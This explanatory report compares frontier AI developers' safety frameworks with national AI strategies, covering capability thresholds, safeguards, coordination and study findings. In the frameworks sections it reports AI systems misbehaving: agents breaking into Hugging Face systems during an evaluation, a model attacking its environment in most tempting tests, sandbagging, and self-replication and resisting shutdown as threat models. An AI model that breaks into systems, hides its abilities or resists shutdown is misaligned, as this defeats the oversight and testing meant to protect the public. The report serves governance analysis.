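# Frontier AI safety frameworks and national AI strategies: structure, goals, coordination, review and effects

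## What safety frameworks and national AI strategies are

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, explains how it will look for severe risks in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets aims for AI across its country and, usually, divides the work among ministries and agencies. Canada published the first national strategy in 2017, and the AI company Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a strategy and 12 companies had published a framework.

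### Safety frameworks

Companies give their safety frameworks different titles. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and the chipmaker Nvidia a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines how the company manages risk and justifies why those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. The justification is the harder part. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Each company therefore sets its own standard and judges itself by it.

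The frameworks mostly address catastrophic risks. In its December 2025 edition, METR found that the twelve policies most often covered models that help someone build a biological weapon, models that help someone mount cyberattacks, and models that automate AI research itself. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. Thresholds are typical of a framework but not required, since METR also counts the policy of the Canadian developer Cohere, which sets none and writes mainly about harms to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code.

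A company writes its framework first for its own staff, who have to run the tests and hold back a release if the results are bad, and then for outsiders who want to know what the company has promised. The framework covers only the company's own models and cannot restrain a competitor. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals.

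METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September of that year. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Only these three companies had detailed policies among those that signed up at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

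At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The signatories included the large American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. They agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. In these they would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they had chosen them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. They also promised to assign internal roles and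 resources for meeting the commitments, and to be open about how they did so, except where openness would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Signatories should seek input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate".

Four more companies signed later. The French summit took place in February 2025, and by March METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In December it counted the same twelve. Nine companies had published in the ten months after Seoul and none in the nine months after that, which suggests that the summit deadline prompted some of them to publish. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the twenty signatories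 as having published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. It leaves out two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR does not regard as frameworks for severe risk from frontier models. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote about AI that runs on its devices.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management of this kind as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. Legal requirements have since given developers a second reason to publish frameworks. Five of the largest developers published new or fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

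### National AI strategies

The most careful count of national AI strategies comes from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which searched for one in each of 205 UN member and non-member states. It counts any document that is strictly about AI and covers the entire country, whatever its title. Governments have called theirs action plans, strategic programmes and policy frameworks.

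Canada's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017 is widely considered the first national AI strategy. China and Finland published theirs the same year. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with 30 more strategies in preparation. The 95 are a little under half of the states they searched. Other published counts differ, partly because their compilers define a strategy differently. The early strategies came from a small group of technologically advanced states and dealt mostly with research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments. Most large economies have since updated their strategies or are doing so, and now put more emphasis on computing power, control over data, and safety.

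A government writes a national AI strategy partly to instruct its own ministries and partly to signal its plans to companies, researchers, investors and other governments. Its authority is far wider than a company's but less direct. A developer can keep a promise to withhold a dangerous model on its own, whereas a government that promises more AI graduates depends on universities, on parliament to pass a budget and, in a federation, on provinces or states with their own powers. A strategy also does not bind private firms by itself, so the government needs a law, a contract or a grant with conditions to do that.

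### What "whole-of-government" means

Governments often describe their AI strategies as "whole-of-government" because AI affects education, industry, defence, health and many other areas. *The Whole-of-Government Approach to Public Sector Reform* (Christensen and Lægreid, 2007) describes the term's origins. In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain, Australia and New Zealand broke up large departments into single-purpose agencies and judged each on its own results, an approach reformers called New Public Management. It neglected the links between agencies. It also moved authority out of the ministries, which left political leaders with less control and less information, though they still took the blame when things went wrong. Tony Blair's government responded in 1997 with "joined-up government", and "whole-of-government" later became the more usual name for much the same thing. A 2004 Australian government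 report defined it as public service agencies "working across portfolio boundaries to achieve a shared goal".

Coordination is meant to stop government agencies from acting without telling each other or working against each other. *The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters, 2018) gives the example of the US Department of Homeland Security, which decided after the attacks of September 2001 that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico. It did not tell the Department of State, which issues passports and suddenly had to produce millions of them. In other cases, agencies know what the others are doing but have conflicting goals, as when an environment agency tries to reduce intensive farming while the agriculture ministry tries to raise output. A similar conflict could arise in AI if an industry ministry tried to attract data centres that the energy ministry did not have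 the electricity to supply.

Peters distinguishes three degrees of coordination. In negative coordination, agencies take each other's decisions into account and avoid conflict. In positive coordination, they look for solutions that benefit all of them. Strategic coordination goes further by arranging programmes in advance around broad goals of the government as a whole. Peters also reproduces a nine-step scale by the political scientist Les Metcalfe. It starts with ministers deciding independently, moves through exchanging information and consulting to arbitration of disputes and central priorities, and ends with a single government strategy. Peters judges that very few sets of organisations ever reach the top steps. A government can publish a document called a strategy even if its ministries are only at the second step, exchanging information.

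A national AI strategy would need more than the document itself. The OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy, names formal ways to settle conflicts between institutions, such as coordinating units and meetings at the head-of-government level. Christensen and Lægreid put more weight on incentives. Shared targets have to count for as much as agency targets, or officials will sensibly put their own agency's first. Peters warns that joint work may also stall if auditors cannot trace the spending and parliament cannot tell who is responsible. Trust and habits of cooperation take years to build, and a cabinet cannot create them by order.

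Both works recognise that agencies specialise for sound reasons and that working across them takes time and staff, and neither treats coordination as good in itself. As of 2007, Christensen and Lægreid had also found no body of hard evidence that whole-of-government reforms had increased either collaboration or leaders' capacity to act, and they acknowledge that the term "whole-of-government" is sometimes little more than a fashion. That label on a national AI strategy should therefore carry little weight until one has seen the committee, the budget and who can overrule a ministry.

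### Neighbouring documents and hard cases

Read literally, Faveri and Bhasin's two tests would admit some documents that are not usually called strategies. A national AI law is strictly about AI and covers the whole country, and the same may be true of a national set of AI ethics principles. In a strategy, the government also states aims for its own action and the means of reaching them. A set of ethics principles need only name values, such as transparency or fairness, which most strategies include alongside other material. The same distinction applies to companies, since a developer can declare itself in favour of responsible AI without saying which risks it will test for.

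A law binds people other than those who wrote it, and courts or regulators enforce it, whereas a framework or strategy mainly describes what its own author will do. Digital strategies fail the first of the two tests because AI is only one of their subjects, alongside others such as broadband and electronic identity. Plans for one ministry or sector fail the second, which is why Faveri and Bhasin exclude the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and armed forces.

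Canada's AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027 is harder to classify. It is devoted to AI and covers the whole federal administration, so it is whole-of-government in the sense used in the joined-up-government literature. But its aims are for the government's own public service, not for Canadian companies, schools or laboratories, and Faveri and Bhasin are right to leave it out. "Whole-of-government" describes how many agencies work together, while "national" describes how much of the country the aims cover, and a document can have either property without the other.

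The European Union's strategy has the opposite problem, since it covers more than one country. Faveri and Bhasin keep it separate from the 95, along with those of the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. The distinction matters because a prime minister can, at least in principle, overrule a minister who ignores the national strategy, while the European Commission has to work with member states that have their own governments, budgets and, in many cases, AI strategies. It therefore has to coordinate between levels of government as well as between departments. Like national governments, the EU can also legislate on the subject its strategy covers.

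Company documents are harder to classify when a developer writes them to satisfy a law. Shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet it, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as designed to meet baseline legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Titles don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of document, because Microsoft had already used the name Frontier Governance Framework for the policy it published after the Seoul summit.

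The compliance document covers at least as wide a range of risks as the voluntary one. OpenAI's compliance document includes harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, though OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory. Harmful manipulation was not among the risk categories METR found in the second version of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which Anthropic removed from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, according to Williams and Freund.

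Both compliance documents are safety frameworks because each sets out how a developer identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its frontier models. The definition does not depend on the developer's motive. However, the compliance documents have force under a statute, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens by describing itself as voluntary. The consequences of breaking a commitment therefore depend on which type of document contains it. Counting companies, as METR does, also makes sense because a count of documents would now include some companies twice.

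### Five questions for a comparison

The safety frameworks of twelve companies and the AI strategies of 95 governments are too different to rank on one scale, but in each, an organisation says publicly what it intends to do about AI, so the same five questions apply to all of them. The first is what the author aims to achieve, and whether it is trying to prevent a harm or bring about a benefit. The second is how far the document binds its author, who may endorse an aim warmly without committing to anything, or make a narrow promise that an outsider can check. The third is how the work is coordinated, including who directs it and who settles disputes, whether between ministries or between a company's safety staff and the people who want to ship the product. The fourth is how soon the author must review the document and what forces it to, which matters a great deal when the models change every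 few months. The fifth, and the hardest to answer for either kind of document, is whether anything happened that would not have happened without it.

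## How a safety framework links capability thresholds to safeguards

Most safety frameworks rest on a conditional rule. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before it trains the model further. The company writes the rule early so that it decides what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished product it wants to sell. The rule is hard to apply because no test can directly measure how likely a model is to help someone kill thousands of people.

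### From threat to decision

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm with an AI model and by what route. One such threat, in the case of biological weapons, is a terrorist with basic technical training who uses a model to make a known biological agent. The threat model identifies the dangerous ability, and the capability threshold sets how much of it is too much. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what they could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

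The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a long run of small improvements could add up to a very large one without any model crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar baseline, a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its two weapons thresholds.

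OpenAI cannot recruit novices and ask them to make a pathogen, so it tests for simpler abilities that such a project would need. Its tests cover five stages, from the first idea, through obtaining and growing the agent, to releasing it. Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help out of the model. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. METR lists this effort to bring out a model's full abilities as a common element of safety frameworks, along with set times for testing, conditions for halting development, oversight of the company's compliance and periodic updates to the policy.

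Even careful tests can underestimate a model. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Models also improve between rounds of tests, so a company needs a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. Anthropic used a fixed sixfold buffer in the first version of its policy but dropped it in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure, but without a fixed buffer, outsiders can no longer check whether Anthropic is keeping to its safety margin.

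Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI guards against misuse through some combination of training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to users OpenAI has reason to trust. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the model's refusals. OpenAI's staff then assess how much risk remains, given how well the safeguards actually work. They can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The company's leadership makes the decision.

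### Risk and control as a pair

Risk managers have a compact way to describe this rule, with two indicators. A key risk indicator measures how large a danger has become, and a key control indicator measures how well the protections against it work. If the risk indicator *R* passes its limit *r*, then the control indicator *C* must reach its own limit *c*:

*R* ≥ *r* ⇒ *C* ≥ *c*

The company decides how much risk it will tolerate, then sets *r* and *c* together so that a model at risk limit *r*, with controls of strength *c*, stays within that tolerance. In a hypothetical case, *r* might be a score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and *c* might be that a team of experts fails to get past the safeguards in 200 hours of trying. If the model scored 70%, the company could release it only after the safeguards had passed that 200-hour test. A much more capable model would probably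 need a higher *c*, which is one reason to have more than one threshold.

Frameworks usually give the risk limit in words and leave the control limit vague. OpenAI identifies an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but publishes no values for them, and its overall test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so don't amount to much of a commitment. I think that criticism would be too strong if applied to the whole framework, which does oblige OpenAI to test for stated abilities. But it is right about the control limit, because an outsider can read what OpenAI regards as dangerous and still can't tell how good the safeguards must be.

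In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. Publishing this figure lets others compare the models' results with the company's promise, although how useful that comparison is depends on how hard the test requests are.

### Three frameworks compared

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. Google DeepMind published its version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The three frameworks' capability thresholds partly overlap.

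| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known agents. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering or synthesis by itself | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked: the same for significant harm. Both cover nuclear and radiological weapons too | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need |
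| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Critical, but exploratory: substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | No threshold |
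| Automated AI research | High: equivalent to a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Critical: AI progress well above historical rates and, as a separate level, automation of any Google team that improves AI | Replaces all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Models acting against their developers' intentions | No threshold of its own, but extra safeguards for models that are High or Critical in another area | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation to threaten human control | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe |

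Threshold labels do not correspond from one company to another, so two models that different companies call "critical" may pose different levels of risk. OpenAI uses "High" for a model that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" for one that opens an unprecedented new route. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", but its critical level for biological weapons concerns much the same kind of attacker as OpenAI's High level. Its lower "Tracked Capability Levels", added in April 2026, cover harm that is significant but not severe.

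OpenAI also sets five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. The harm a capability could cause must have a plausible causal route, be measurable through tests of the model, and be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale and at the same cost with earlier tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework.

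Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to what a model would have to contribute to them. In its February 2025 framework, the top level applied to models that would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios it had identified, so a model that only matched help available elsewhere might not qualify. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks from the same month were closer to the other three, with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy or automated AI research.

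The companies differ more in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. At a critical level, Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk and adds a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At a tracked level, it only assesses the remaining risk. For misuse, Google DeepMind must complete this work before releasing a model outside the company, but not before further development or internal use. For automated AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), high-risk internal uses also need approval, because a model could do damage from inside the company without being released.

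For protection against the theft of model weights, Google DeepMind uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends "Security Level 2+" at its critical thresholds for misuse, and level 4 for full automation of AI research. Level 2+ is RAND's second level with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google DeepMind calls these levels recommendations, and it may accept a lower one if other developers protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, is therefore generous in describing level 2+ as a higher standard to which the company commits.

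For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It separates the two because it decided in February 2026 to drop its promise to keep risk at acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The two columns differ most for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers, which it thinks would probably mean security around RAND's level 4. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its industry recommendations for non-novel weapons and for misaligned models. It states no such expectation for novel weapons.

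Anthropic's recommendations also set out a result to achieve, whereas earlier versions of its policy listed specific controls. A developer should make "a strong argument" that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The measures in the table are what such an argument would probably need, rather than requirements in themselves. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid for capabilities that do not exist yet. The drawback is that judging whether a developer's controls are sufficient depends on how persuasive its argument is.

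All three companies also allow marginal risk to affect the decision. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements, provided it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says so publicly, and remains more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models in its assessment. Anthropic promises to explain how any such comparison influenced its decision and to acknowledge when the absolute risk is still significant.

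For a single release the reasoning is sound, because withholding a model prevents little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can help to justify the next. The fixed baselines of 2021 or 2023 keep a company from overlooking gradual growth in its models' capabilities, but it can still decide that the growth no longer matters because other developers' models have matched it. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's limits this effect somewhat, but does not set a minimum level of protection.

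### A threshold in numbers

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains one of the few figures in the three frameworks. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress reaches at least double its normal rate for reasons plausibly related to the automation of research.

"Double the rate" means that two normal years of progress happen in one. In its worked example, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power, or compute, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, so "effective" compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two normal years it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress at double the rate means 81-fold growth in one year. Simply doubling the nine would give 18-fold growth, which is only about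 1.3 times the normal rate.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity among researchers. If AI tools made algorithms improve twice as fast, efficiency would rise 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. With compute still growing 3-fold, the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal rate. Reaching 81-fold, twice the normal rate, with the same growth in compute would require efficiency to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. The calculation also assumes that twice the research effort gives twice the progress, which Anthropic points out is not necessarily true.

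For a model to cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period (at least three generations of models) it has seen without them. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 9-fold. The tools would have doubled the rate, fitting two years of progress into one, but the model would not cross the threshold because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026. It wants the threshold to catch the start of a process in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI, and steady growth is weaker evidence of that. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

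OpenAI's corresponding figure is much higher. One of its signs of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation of progress, such as that from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, five times the normal rate would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth, if it lasted a full year. A company could therefore reach double speed, and Anthropic's threshold with it, well before it met OpenAI's numerical test. OpenAI also has an earlier sign, a superhuman AI research scientist, so it need not wait for the acceleration. Google DeepMind's threshold of progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" has no number.

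### What the frameworks aim at and leave out

All three companies aim to keep severe harm unlikely, but none specifies how unlikely in its rules for accepting risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis and says that it balances safety with innovation. Anthropic defines the harm most narrowly, using "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

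These aims leave out most of the harms people encounter in daily use, such as bias, fraud and loss of privacy. All three companies cover lesser harms in other policies, but their frameworks set no capability thresholds for those harms, so the harms cannot trigger the frameworks' rules against release. Slow harms are especially unlikely to qualify under OpenAI's framework, because it requires damage to be immediate or irremediable. A gradual loss of jobs or public trust could affect millions of people without meeting that requirement.

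Frameworks drop some severe risks because they are hard to test. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a group of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That is a reasonable account of what OpenAI can measure, but it does not make the danger smaller. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown, is also less prominent than it was. In 2024 METR listed it among the threats covered by the first three frameworks. OpenAI now treats it as a research category because it considers the threat model not mature enough, and the current documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no separate threshold for it.

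OpenAI's removal of persuasion caused more disagreement. The company argued that the problem mostly needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that many risks need a response from society, and that this does not excuse the developer from doing its part. He also noted that OpenAI's first version had described a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, at least for that upper level, since a model with such power could plausibly cause harm on any scale OpenAI cares about. It is unclear, though, whether anyone can measure this ability well. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, but calls it exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

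Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks is the most striking in view of what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### When a test can no longer rule a threshold out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites strong results in preliminary evaluations and expert judgement. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached the threshold, but it no longer had the evidence to show that the model was below it.

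Frameworks are weakest at this point, because tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the upper limit of its ability remained unknown. A failed test is also inconclusive, because the testers may have used the model badly or the model may have held back. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among its research categories, and says it would respond by finding a way around the sandbagging or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

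The framework has two rules relevant to such a case. If a model reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach a Critical level, it must add safeguards during development. OpenAI's response was closer to the second rule. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let others continue under closer monitoring.

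OpenAI had already slowed its training because some of its AI agents, not including Astra, had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The paper also estimates that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The break-in and the threshold both contributed to the delays and the extra computing, so these effects cannot be attributed to the threshold alone.

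OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Because Astra might have seen the ExploitBench problems in training, OpenAI had built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This evidence is strong and fits the wording of the threshold reasonably closely.

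The evidence on safeguards was harder to judge. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, to 8.5%. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also used classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. In another test, OpenAI gave the models tempting chances to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

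OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The risk indicator had passed its limit, and OpenAI had plainly improved the paired control indicator, but there was no published control limit to check the improvement against. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. When Astra came out, the company had promised a revision but was still using the 2025 text.

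A developer can handle this kind of uncertainty by writing it into the threshold. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Anthropic similarly requires only that sabotage be plausible. An inconclusive test is then enough to trigger the next set of safeguards. Such a threshold will also apply to some harmless models, which is tolerable if the first safeguards impose little burden but much less so if the company has to stop training.

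OpenAI has since moved towards putting the burden of proof on the developer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Anthropic, whose recommendations already take the form of arguments, adds that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

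## How a national strategy links aims to programmes

A safety framework requires stronger safeguards only if a model becomes dangerous enough. A national AI strategy has aims that don't depend on such a condition, such as getting more firms to use AI, and the government has to turn them into programmes that someone runs and funds. A strategy usually starts with a vision, followed by aims, policy instruments, a budget and indicators, but some of these are often missing.

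### From a vision to an indicator

The vision is a general picture of the country's future with AI. The aims are the changes needed to achieve it, and the policy instruments are the government's means of making those changes. A government can fund research, lend to firms, regulate, train people, buy AI products for its own use (public procurement), or coordinate its ministries. The budget shows how much of this it can afford. Indicators, such as the share of firms using AI, show whether the country is getting closer to its aims.

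A single gap in the links between an aim and a programme can leave the aim without effect. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises that all post-secondary students will have access to "trusted AI agents". It doesn't specify a programme, funding amount or date, so a university can't tell whether to wait for a federal service or buy its own.

Some policy instruments need hardly any budget. Under the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, federal agencies are to repeal rules that hinder AI and to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The government would be buying such models anyway, so this condition costs it little extra and lets it influence how companies build them.

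The most common instruments are ones that governments already used for science and education. Azin and Zandhessami (2025) coded national strategies, along with related action plans and budget documents, in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*. They found research funding in 95% of the strategies, skills programmes in 85%, regulatory frameworks in 75% and coordination mechanisms in 65%. Only 40% offered tax incentives for adopting AI. Public procurement is one of the ten instruments on their coding list, but they don't report how common it is.

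They also scored how clearly each strategy linked its aims to its instruments. Each pair of an aim and an instrument scored 1 if the two merely appeared in the same document, 2 if the text implied a connection, and 3 if it explained how the instrument would serve the aim. Some 85% of strategies explicitly tied economic competitiveness to research funding. By contrast, 30% had both a workforce aim and a skills programme but never connected them. A government with such a strategy could pay to train thousands of AI graduates even though the workers it expects AI to displace are clerks and drivers. Ethical aims appeared in 85% of strategies, but many governments developed them in less detail than their economic aims.

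These figures are shaky. Azin and Zandhessami say their sample has "15-20" strategies. Their table lists 20, none later than 2021, although they draw conclusions about a wave of strategies lasting until 2025. In a sample of 20, each strategy counts for five percentage points, so the gap between regulation and coordination is a difference of two countries. They also describe the link between ethical aims and regulation both as a common weakness and as one of the strongest links, present in 68% of strategies. A share of 68% is impossible in a sample of 20. Many strategies plausibly fail to connect their aims to their instruments, but this study can't establish how many.

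### Shared words, different means

The August 2026 study by Faveri and Bhasin has a firmer basis. They searched 205 states and analysed the 74 national documents they could obtain in English, along with the three regional strategies. A country that has updated its strategy can count more than once. They drew up a list of themes from the texts, then reread each document and recorded which themes it contained, keeping the passage that justified each decision. They sorted the themes into goals (what a government wants to accomplish), approaches (how it will do so) and principles (the values it will respect).

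| Theme | Type | Documents, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments now share much of their language but still choose different means, which the researchers call divergence within convergence. Almost every document favours ethical AI, yet fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles, and fewer than 30 plan public consultations or focus on laws and regulation. A promise of ethical AI may therefore mean a law with fines in one country and a voluntary certificate in another. Faveri and Bhasin also warn of "ethics washing", in which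 governments adopt ethical language without acting on it.

The counts don't fully support that warning. A government may leave human rights out of its AI strategy because its constitution and courts already protect them. Faveri and Bhasin suggest a similar reason for the low figure on national security, which many governments cover in separate strategies. The 23 documents are also only those that make human rights a goal, while the coding scheme includes human rights as a principle too.

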